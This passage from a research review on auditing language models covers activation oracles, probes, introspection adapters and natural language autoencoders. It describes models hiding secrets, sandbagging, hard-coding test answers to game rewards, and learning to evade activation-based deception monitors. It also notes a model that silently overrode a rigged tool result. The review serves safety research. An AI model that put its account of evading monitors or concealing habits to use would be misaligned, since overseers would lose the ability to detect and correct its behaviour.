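Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded activations. All the activations came from ordinary models before any fine-tuning, but the oracles still recovered some of what fine-tuning had added. Cywiński and colleagues had built models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

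An auditor can get a verdict from an oracle by comparing the scores it gives to two possible answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed, because an oracle may favor whichever comes last. If "evaluation" scores 0.5 lower than "deployment" when listed first and 1.5 higher when listed last, the average difference is 0.5 in favor of "evaluation", and the rest is due to the order.

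With a longer list of candidates, this resembles a concealed information test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words. When the oracles answered freely, they were right 17% to 65% of the time. Scoring each of the 20 words directly, with the right word always on the list, raised accuracy for every oracle and more than doubled it for one.

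Torrielli and colleagues found that the confidence an oracle reported did not indicate whether its answer was right, and one oracle reported higher confidence on average when it was wrong. The choice of layer also matters a great deal. The same oracle named 6% of the secret words from activations halfway through the network and 41% from activations three-quarters of the way through. Researchers can choose the better layer because they know the secret words, but an auditor would have to choose a layer by testing other models and hope that the choice carries over.

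### Twenty models that hide a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, tests whether training an oracle on the activations of a model that hides something makes the oracle better at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Half of the models give hints without naming the word, and half refuse to discuss it. Within each half, they trained some models only on the secret-word game and others on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation.

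They recorded activations in five situations, including requests for a hint, attempts to extract the word, and unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?" In another situation, the model's reply was a fixed phrase such as "I understand." This is an important check because any good player can guess the word from a hint, so an oracle could find it by reconstructing the hint's text, without reading anything the model had not revealed. A standard oracle still did well on hint-giving models when their reply was a fixed phrase, so it wasn't relying on the hints alone.

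The effect of the oracle's training was clearest on hint-giving models that had trained only on the game:

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on a model with the same secret therefore made the oracle much worse. It lost 59 points, compared with 23 when the secret was a different word, so 36 points of the loss were specific to the word. All the oracles did worse on models that refuse, and they differed less from one another.

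The 94% is probably near the upper limit of what an oracle can do, because these models were trained only on the game. The secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues tested were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation.

### Why the fault lies with the reader

All three kinds of oracle read activations from the same models, and the standard kind usually found the word. The activations must therefore have contained the information, so the failure must have been in the other oracles.

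Bersia and Gaintseva applied the logit lens to the oracles themselves. When a hint-giving model was hiding "leaf", the last layer of the standard oracle typically ranked that word 3rd. The oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model ranked it 8,788th. For "moon", the rank fell from 1st to 267th. A probe on the oracles' activations could still tell the five words apart about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Switching off the oracle's adapter in layers 18 to 23 made the missing word more probable again. Switching it off in the early or final layers had no consistent benefit.

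They also trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the opposite. The blind spot therefore depends on the oracle's training rather than on the model it reads. This blind spot resembles the blocked reports of some concealing models, though nobody trained these oracles to conceal anything.

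Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot in other models and suggest a simple explanation. Roughly speaking, the activations for a text x consist of a part that is always there and a part that changes with the text:

h(x) = m + d(x)

The oracle's training questions are all about the text, so the right answers depend on d(x), and the oracle learns to ignore m. If the model that produced the activations has a habit that affects everything it processes, the oracle also learns to ignore the trace of that habit. An oracle trained on a model without the habit doesn't learn to ignore the trace, so the trace stands out when that oracle reads a model with the habit.

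Fornasiere and colleagues' main experiment used small models with a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model seldom detected that preference in other models, even when they had acquired it through a different kind of training, but it detected the submarine models about as well as a standard oracle did. Each oracle was built on top of the model with the habit, so one built on a secret-keeping model might simply have inherited its reluctance to say the word. The Italian-food and submarine models weren't trained to keep secrets, so the Italian-food result shows that a blind spot can develop without that reluctance.

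An auditor should therefore train the oracle on a version of the model from before it learned the behavior. Such a version may not exist if the behavior developed gradually or during the model's original training. Introspection adapters have a similar weakness with behaviors that were already in the base model.

### When a near-perfect probe recognizes the model

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes to identify the secret word from the activations of the hiding models. The probes were more than 98% accurate in every situation, including the arithmetic questions. But they may only have learned to tell the models apart, so their accuracy doesn't prove that the models always represent their secret word.

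The problem is how the researchers divided the data. For each situation, they had 100 examples from each of the 20 models, plus 100 from ordinary Qwen3-8B. They trained the probe on a random four-fifths of these examples and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every example had been tested. Each probe therefore trained on about 80 examples from every model it later had to classify. If fine-tuning changes each model's activations in a distinctive way, the probe could learn to recognize the four "moon" models by those changes without detecting anything related to the moon.

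Fine-tuning does leave marks in a model's activations that a probe can detect. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five base models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. For four of the five, a probe could tell the versions apart perfectly from one of the first three layers. Zolfaghari then fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.99 to 1.00).

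The first probe wasn't simply detecting fine-tuning, because the direction that separated honest from dishonest models was mostly unrelated to the one that marked fine-tuning in general. But the probe hadn't found a general sign of dishonesty either. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing.

A fairer test of the secret-word probes would keep all of a model's examples in either the training set or the test set, such as by training on three of the "moon" models and testing on the fourth. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that their main test didn't do this. In a further check, they trained probes on one type of model in one situation and tested them on the others. They report that the word remained broadly readable, which is better evidence than the near-perfect scores because some of these tests used models the probe hadn't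 been trained on.

The results on the arithmetic questions still suggest that the probes partly detect which model they are reading. Fornasiere and colleagues found that no oracle could recover a secret word from activations on unrelated prompts. The activations may encode the word in a form that oracles can't verbalize, but a mark unrelated to the word's meaning would explain the result equally well.

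The same caution applies to the probe inside the oracles, which had only ten hiding models to tell apart and was trained and tested on the same ones. The recovery after the researchers switched off part of the adapter is therefore more convincing evidence than the probe that the word was still there. Keeping related examples together doesn't always change a result, but researchers can't know this without trying it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of the same problem together changed the AUC by no more than 0.003.

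### Vague and invented answers

Oracles also make mistakes unrelated to the choice of training model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to reduce two of them, answers too vague to check and specific answers that are false. A vague answer is little more useful to an auditor than no answer, and an invented one can mislead her as badly as a hallucinated report.

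Both complaints come from earlier tests by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They asked an oracle about a model's reasoning on problems in subjects such as geometry and physics, and 49.4% of the answers were generic. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which would be true during almost any math problem. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was thinking about the number of eggs laid by two hens.

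An oracle may give some correct answers without reading the model's thoughts. Much of its training consists of reconstructing nearby text, so it can answer many questions by recovering a few words and reasoning from them. Jakkli and colleagues tested this with puzzles that either included or left out a necessary fact. They recorded activations on phrases that were identical in both versions, so the nearby words were the same whether or not the fact was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. An oracle can also answer from its own general knowledge, which is why *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends also running every test without activations.

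Bauer and colleagues replaced the part of the oracle's training data that they thought encouraged guessing. They had another language model split a piece of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers instead of one. On a set of tests where guessing scores 0 and a perfect oracle scores 1, all their changes together raised the average from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented answers rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and the score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so vagueness remains a serious problem.

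The auditor can also ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree. In a secret-word test, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. In 1,000 cases, this filter would keep about 183 correct answers and discard about 283. It also does not catch errors that the oracle makes consistently. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number a model was about to produce, it kept answering "the number 10" for different sums.

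The two groups disagree about whether oracles can detect flattery. Jakkli and colleagues reported results close to chance. Bauer and colleagues think this was mostly because the oracle says "no" by default. On their own version of the task, the oracle's yes-or-no answers were right 50% of the time, but comparing its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83. A default "no" can't fully explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues also used the AUC and got 0.60 at best. However, they used only 20 prompts and a different model.

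Even when trained specifically for a narrow task, oracles matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. Unlike probes, though, oracles can answer questions nobody has collected labeled examples for. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders, which learn to translate activations into text and back, to become a better starting point for training oracles.

A comparison from November 2026 puts oracles behind several simpler methods. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and activations and answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The researchers trained it on questions whose answers they could check against what the assistant actually did. They then tested several methods on sycophancy, lying, cheating on programming tasks and similar behavior:

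| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be more honest | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |

The oracle was hardly better than simply asking the model. But the models in these tests had not been trained to conceal anything. Such training should make asking less effective but may not affect the oracle. On AuditBench, where the models had been trained to conceal their habits, the oracle beat plain chat for some habits.

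### When the verdict feeds back into training

In all these experiments, the researchers used the detector only after training the model. A developer with a good detector may also want to use it during training, by penalizing whatever it flags. The model might then become honest, or it might learn to evade the detector. People who practiced with individual feedback learned to hide the eye movements that gave them away, and a detector's penalty gives a model similar feedback.

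*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) used a lie detector to label examples as better or worse, then trained a model on those labels. According to the title, this kind of training can lead to either honesty or evasion.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) at the research organization FAR.AI studied a more realistic case than earlier experiments, which had directly rewarded models for harmful output. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to program, rewarding it when its code passed a set of tests. The model could cheat by writing the expected answers into the code. For example, if a test checks whether a program sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly, the program could just print 1, 2, 3. Models discover such tricks without being taught. During training, a probe for deception read the model's activations, and the model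 lost reward when the probe detected deception.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **Honest policy.** The model does not deceive.
- **Obfuscated activations.** The model writes deceptive text, but its activations no longer trigger the detector.
- **Obfuscated policy.** The model writes deceptive text of a kind that gets past the detector.

The detector doesn't fire in any of the three cases, so the developer can't use it at the end of training to tell which one she has. She needs a separate check on behavior, such as new tests that a program with memorized answers would fail.

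Obfuscated activations appeared whether or not the researchers penalized the model. They arose because the model's internal representations gradually changed during reinforcement learning, and the penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Taufeeque and colleagues show that theory predicts this effect of the penalty for policy gradient methods, the standard family of reinforcement learning methods for language models. A probe can therefore stop working during training even if the developer never uses it as a penalty, so the developer would have to check it against fresh labeled examples after each round.

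Honest models emerged when two settings were both high enough. One was the size of the detector penalty. The other was the strength of KL regularization, which penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behavior. A typical objective with both terms is

average of (r − λs) − β KL(π, π₀)

where r is the reward for passing the tests, s is the detector's score, and KL measures how much the outputs of the trained model π differ from those of the original model π₀. The developer sets λ and β. If a cheat earns a reward of 1 and the detector gives it a score of 0.8, cheating still pays 0.6 when λ is 0.5, but costs 0.6 when λ is 2.

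Hochberg's simple model of cheating suggests why both settings might be necessary. The penalty reduces what a model gains from open cheating, but the model can still gain from concealed cheating unless concealment also reduces the gain. Strong KL regularization may work partly by doing this, because it penalizes departures from the model's usual behavior and concealment requires such departures. But stronger regularization also limits what the model can learn from the rest of its training.

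Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that such detectors are viable training signals for tasks where models tend to exploit the reward. Their result may not extend to a hidden habit such as playing down car safety, where the developer has no tests to check whether the model has stopped.

The AuditBench and secret-word models were trained to hide things in what they write, but their training didn't penalize what their activations revealed. Probes and oracles can often read these models, but this is little reassurance about a model whose training did target its activations. *Neural Chameleons* shows that models can be fine-tuned to evade activation monitors they didn't encounter in training. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) shows that a party who controls a model's weights can defeat an introspection adapter. An auditor who gets a model from someone she doesn't trust should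 therefore give little weight to a clean result from either kind of tool.

A developer who controls the training can avoid some of this pressure by rewarding accurate reports instead of penalizing the model for what a detector finds. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* was rewarded only for correct answers about the assistant. The researchers used additional training to keep the assistant's behavior close to the original. Every other method they compared, including the activation oracle, worked better on average on the retrained assistant than on the original. They have not tested whether this would also happen with an assistant that had already learned to conceal a habit.

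## False reports and how much a confession proves

Even if an auditor gets a silent model to report its behaviors, the audit can fail because the model may report behaviors it doesn't have. Introspection adapters often produce such false reports, and Shenoy and colleagues found the problem especially bad on the original model, before any fine-tuning.

### What the wrong answers contain

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared an introspection adapter with SAR on seven models with a hidden behavior and one control, and looked closely at the wrong answers. The adapter reported the behavior correctly on every question for a model that formats its answers as a computer terminal session, but almost never for a model that turns word-counting tasks into requests for cooperation. For that model and one that switches to French, at least 99% of the answers confidently described some other behavior.

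A language model sorted the wrong answers into five kinds: invented behaviors, partial matches, remarks that would be true of any chatbot, answers that performed the behavior instead of describing it, and incoherent text. Invented behaviors, the most harmful kind, made up 59% of all answers with the introspection adapter and 29% with SAR. Four people and two other language models then judged a sample of the answers without knowing which method had produced them. Their judgments make SAR's advantage look smaller:

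| Who judged | Invented, introspection adapter | Invented, SAR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 59% | 29% | 2.0 |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% | 1.7 |
| The two language models among them | 60% | 37% | 1.6 |
| Three volunteers | 51% | 40% | 1.3 |

By majority vote, the human raters also accepted only 64% of the sampled answers that the original judge had called correct, so the published success rates are probably too high. Even a correct report can be partly invented, since both methods often named the right behavior but made up its trigger, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish.

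The control model, the only one not trained to conceal a behavior, learned only from ordinary requests and human-written answers, which reinforced its tendency to be thorough. Without an adapter, it mentioned this tendency on 55% of the questions. SAR raised the figure to 72%, but the introspection adapter made the model's self-reports less accurate. With that adapter, the model mentioned its thoroughness on 36% of the questions, and most of its wrong answers were invented quirks.

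### Why an adapter always has something to report

Every model in the introspection adapter's training set had been given a behavior, and the right answer always named it. An ideal reporter trained on such a set would judge each possible behavior b by

P(b | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | b) × P_train(b)

where P_train(b) is the share of training models with that behavior. The share with no behavior is zero, so no amount of evidence could make "nothing unusual" the best answer. A real adapter is not an ideal reporter, but its training pushes it in the same direction.

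The formula may also explain why the adapter correctly reported misaligned behaviors less often after training on models with benign roles. Its answers partly reflect what its makers expected to find. Shenoy and colleagues suggest using more kinds of training models, with fewer examples of each, and mixing harmful and harmless behaviors within each kind.

Their second training stage, which was supposed to suppress invented reports, doesn't teach the adapter to stay silent either. A platitude scores higher than an invented behavior, but still too low to serve as the better answer in a training pair, so the adapter never learns to prefer an empty answer to an invented one. SAR has a similar bias because the answer openings in its training data, such as "A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I", commit the model to naming something.

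### False confessions without an adapter

Models without an adapter can also confess falsely when asked yes-or-no questions. *Did you lie?* reports that unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to at least four of 22 items about hidden objectives and training. It said yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective". When Blandfort and Pawar instead asked models to estimate how often they misbehave, the estimates were too low by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

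The rebuilt auditing-game model, which does have a hidden objective, gave the same two answers. Its "yes" was true but useless as evidence, because ordinary Llama says the same. The model made three true admissions, but only one differed from Llama's answer. It said it would exploit a new reward model bias if somebody told it about one. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. The sandbagging models Cedar and Oak correctly said they had been trained to underperform on certain evaluations, but ordinary Llama said this too.

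How much an admission proves depends on the base model. On questions about four AuditBench habits, unmodified Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. A 40% confession rate from a fine-tuned model would therefore be twice the highest rate for unmodified Llama but 16 times the highest rate for unmodified Qwen. An auditor should also question the base model without an adapter. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that supplying a neutral opening led the original Llama to make a false claim both with and without the introspection adapter.

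Attempts to make a model more honest can add false confessions, as honesty steering did on AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent a steering tool that showed the normal and steered answers side by side, and the agent spent its time investigating the differences. It found the model's actual hidden behavior in 22.3% of attempts, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat. The agent could still chat normally when it had this tool, so it would probably have done better not to use it.

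### What one claim is worth

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a confession as evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(claim | habit) / P(claim | no habit)

The introspection adapter produced claims of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of those from AuditBench models, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, which is odds of 1 to 19. After one claim, the odds are

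(1/19) × 2.1 = 0.11

which is a probability of about 10%. The claim has doubled her suspicion, but the model is still probably not sandbagging.

To raise the probability from 5% to 95%, she would need a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361. If sandbagging models still made the claim in 33.0% of answers, other models would have to make it in fewer than one answer in 1,000. *Did you lie?* distinguishes between using a lie detector as one of many auditing tools and using it to support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A ratio of 2.1 may be enough for the first use but is far too low for the second.

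Even the ratio of 2.1 is uncertain, because it comes from only two sandbagging models. Shenoy and colleagues also had no harmless models built on Llama 70B to compare them with; the AuditBench models have hidden habits of their own. If harmless models claimed to sandbag in 25% of their answers, the ratio would be 1.3, and one claim would raise the probability of sandbagging only from 5% to 6.5%. The adapter may also be responding to an irrelevant feature, such as a style of answering, that these sandbagging models share with the ones in its training set.

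### Why repeated answers prove less than they seem to

Repeated answers to the same question all come from the same model and the same adapter, so whatever caused a first false claim is likely to cause more. Multiplying the odds by 2.1 for each new claim would raise the probability from 5% to 68% after five claims in a row and to 99% after ten, but this would be correct only if the answers were independent evidence.

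Suppose that every sandbagging model makes the claim in 33.0% of its answers, and that half of all other models never make it while the other half make it in 31.6%, which gives the same average of 15.8%. The first claim still has a ratio of 2.1. After a few hundred answers, the auditor knows that her model makes the claim about a third of the time. This rules out the models that never make it, but she can hardly tell 31.6% from 33.0%. The ratio for all the answers together is therefore about 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the probability of sandbagging is still about 10%. With more answers, she can measure more precisely how often this model makes the claim, but she has to test other models to learn what that frequency means.

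Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that models sometimes repeat their mistakes, even on trivia. They asked two models 100 questions and compared each answer with three more from the same model. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These numbers are small, but they show that a model's answers can all agree and still be wrong.

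A second adapter trained on different families of behavior would provide somewhat more independent evidence. If a claim comes only from a family in the first adapter's training set, it should be less common with a second adapter that wasn't trained on that family. A true report should be more likely to appear with both.

### Why ten guesses say little about precision

AuditBench's main score doesn't measure precision, the share of reports that are true, because it counts an attempt as a success if any of ten guesses is right. The agent with the introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of attempts, but if each success included only one right guess, just 5.9% of its guesses would be right.

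Precision would be even lower if most models had no hidden habit. Suppose a developer audits 100 models, five of which have one, and gets ten guesses about each model. About three of the 1,000 guesses would be right. Some of the others might describe real problems, because the base model can have faults that nobody implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the scoring.

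Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalization rate doesn't measure precision. A more informative benchmark would include models with no hidden behavior and report how often the agent's first guess is right, as well as how often at least one of its ten guesses is.

### Controls, calibration and permission to abstain

An examiner using the concealed information test can set in advance the chance of wrongly flagging an innocent person, but an auditor has to measure the rate of false reports. This requires control models built on the same base and fine-tuned on ordinary data. If none of n controls produces a particular false report, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/n. That limit is 10% with 30 controls and 1% with 300.

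Some of the control models should be unusual in harmless ways. Singh and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model has to report whether researchers have tampered with its activations. Two of the three models they tested rarely reported tampering when nothing had happened, but often did when the researchers had manipulated the prompt instead. Similarly, an adapter might report little about an ordinary model but still produce a false report about one that overuses double negatives.

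Yes-or-no questions need controls too. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) warns that in small models a general bias towards answering "yes" can look like introspection. Its test compares "Did you detect an injected thought?" with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" If changing the activations raises the probability of "yes" equally for both, the model hasn't detected anything.

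With enough controls, an auditor could calibrate each claim separately. The introspection adapter often falsely reports that a model plays down medical emergencies, so this claim should carry little weight, while a specific claim that the adapter has never made about a control should carry much more.

The adapter also needs a reason to abstain when the evidence is weak. Suppose its training gives 1 point for a correct report, 0 for abstaining and −w for a false report. If p is the probability that the report is correct, reporting is worthwhile only when

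p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 0, even a wild guess is worth making. With w = 1, a report is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with w = 3, only if it is more than 75% likely. The training set would also have to include models for which the right answer is "nothing to report". The drawback is that the adapter would stay silent about more real habits, which is what concealment training is meant to achieve. Shenoy and colleagues mention both calibration and abstention as possible future work.

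### Checking a report against behavior

The most direct way to check a confession is to test for the reported behavior and compare the results with those of a control. This is harder if the behavior needs a trigger, especially since the model may have invented the trigger it reports.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a check that doesn't require the trigger. They train the suspect model on obvious examples of the suspected behavior but let the training change only a small, random fraction p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this by

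R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the weights)

and compare the result with control models or control behaviors. For example, an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of an adapter's weights, R was 0.64 for this behavior. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier search had found in the model.

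The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, although their concealment training had used KTO. Kane and colleagues had screened 13 models and kept the seven that clearly showed their habits. The training examples were related to each habit but didn't match it exactly, so a positive result is better evidence for a report's general subject than for its details. The fraction of weights trained also has to be right, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many hides the difference. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

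If a language model grades these checks, it may make the same mistakes as the self-report. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behavior by 151 people and by several language models. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09. For responsiveness, one of the five traits, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but at 0.18 with the human ones. An auditor who uses a language model to confirm a confession should therefore have people grade some of the same answers.

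## Concealment that was not planted by researchers

Researchers planted the secrets in most of the concealing models described so far in order to test audits. An auditor of a released model doesn't know whether it has a secret, and any secret would come from much longer and more varied training. Results on planted secrets are useful to that auditor only if unplanted ones are similar.

### How far planted secrets stand for real ones

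Planted behaviors may be too easy to find. Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in nearly the same direction regardless of the input, as happened with the models trained on risky choices. A tool that detects this shift may do well in tests without being good at finding concealed behavior in general. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* and add that planted dishonesty may be unlike the dishonesty that ordinary training produces.

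One remedy is to test detectors on models that became deceptive without researchers' help, but scoring a detector requires someone to label each example as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet do this confidently for strategic deception, in which a model creates a false belief to achieve something.

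It is hard to tell strategic deception from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could look skeptical and see whether the dog gives up. Smith and colleagues likewise recommend changing a model's situation slightly and watching how its behavior changes, but they warn that this takes a lot of work.

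Roleplay is another problem because a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to mislead anybody. Researchers often assign such characters because models have seldom deceived anyone in their usual role as helpful assistants. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may be honest.

Fine-tuning a model to deceive leaves its motives and beliefs just as uncertain. Smith and colleagues also consider labeling falsehoods instead of intentions, relying on the model's written reasoning, and collecting cases from ordinary use. They think each could help but none is enough alone.

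The lack of labels matters less for a self-report audit than for a deception detector. An auditor can check whether a model plays down car safety by asking it about cars, without settling whether it means to deceive. She needs to know what the model believes only if she wants to claim that it is aware of the habit and is hiding it.

Developers already use planted cases as evidence about real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. The report concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" based on that experience, whereas its assessment of the models themselves supports "unlikely". It seems right to draw the weaker conclusion from the planted cases.

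### Models trained to censor

Casademunt and colleagues studied commercial models whose developers had trained them to withhold facts, so the concealment was deliberate but not planted by researchers. Open models from Chinese companies often refuse to answer or give false answers when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

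The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 such topics. They kept 100 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. To get the right answers, they collected facts that an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, mentioned repeatedly, and had a third model check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts include candles and the "Goddess of Democracy".

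Most of the tests used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Casademunt and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. The smaller model revealed 26% of the facts without any special method and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. These examples were unrelated to the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from what the model already knew.

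Two methods that don't change the weights also worked well. One had the model complete a text as an "Unbiased AI" introduced in the opening. The other placed 16 unrelated questions, with the model's own correct answers, before the question being tested. Both also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, all three of which had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No method eliminated all false answers.

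Some of these methods seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Putting random chat examples before the question also made the tested model's responses noticeably more honest, and so did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset. However, fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made the tested model's responses less honest.

These results only partly match those from planted secrets. Text completion was among the best methods both on the censored models and on AuditBench. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well on AuditBench, but it made the censored models less honest than direct questioning did. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then answered it with its standard censored account.

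### Asking a censored model to judge its own answer

The simplest lie detector Casademunt and colleagues tested was the censored model itself. They showed the model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether each answer was accurate. It did almost as well at this as GPT-4.1-mini. The training that made the model give false answers had therefore left it largely able to recognize them.

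The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When asked directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, Qwen3-32B still did well, though with more false alarms. The smaller model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor should therefore present a suspect answer to the model as someone else's.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of examples. In each pair, the model makes the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The probe did nearly as well as self-judgment on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. Its training data included no censored topics, so its performance suggests that the models represent their censored answers as false. For all the detectors, the researchers left out answers on which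 their measures of honesty disagreed, so the detectors would probably do worse on everything the models say.

These experiments show that concealment learned in commercial training can leave the hidden knowledge intact, as concealment planted by researchers usually does. But the models were hiding facts about the world, and every question named the subject, which an auditor looking for an unknown habit can't do. The developers also intended the censorship, so the results may not apply to unintended concealment.

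### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no question and no list of suspected secrets. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to read. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training makes the average error small:

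L = E[ |h − R(z)|² ]

Here R(z) is the reconstructed activation. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction gets worse, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[ |h − m|² ]

where m is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

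The loss does not require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries, then penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, which is good evidence against a private code.

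The NLA's texts contain some made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are right more often than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighboring words. The researchers therefore read the texts for themes and check what they find by other means.

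Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used an NLA to investigate why an early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

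In another case, the researchers gave the model a calculation whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The texts referred to deception only at the point where the model reported its answer, and the researchers think the model was noticing the conflict then rather than planning to deceive.

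Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. An investigator agent with an NLA could identify the objective without the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible, but the NLA didn't help it find significantly more of the individual habits. On the Llama reconstruction, the introspection adapter named 16 habits but no objective, so the two tools may complement each other. The NLA results depended on the choice of layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but never reward models.

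### Unspoken beliefs about being tested

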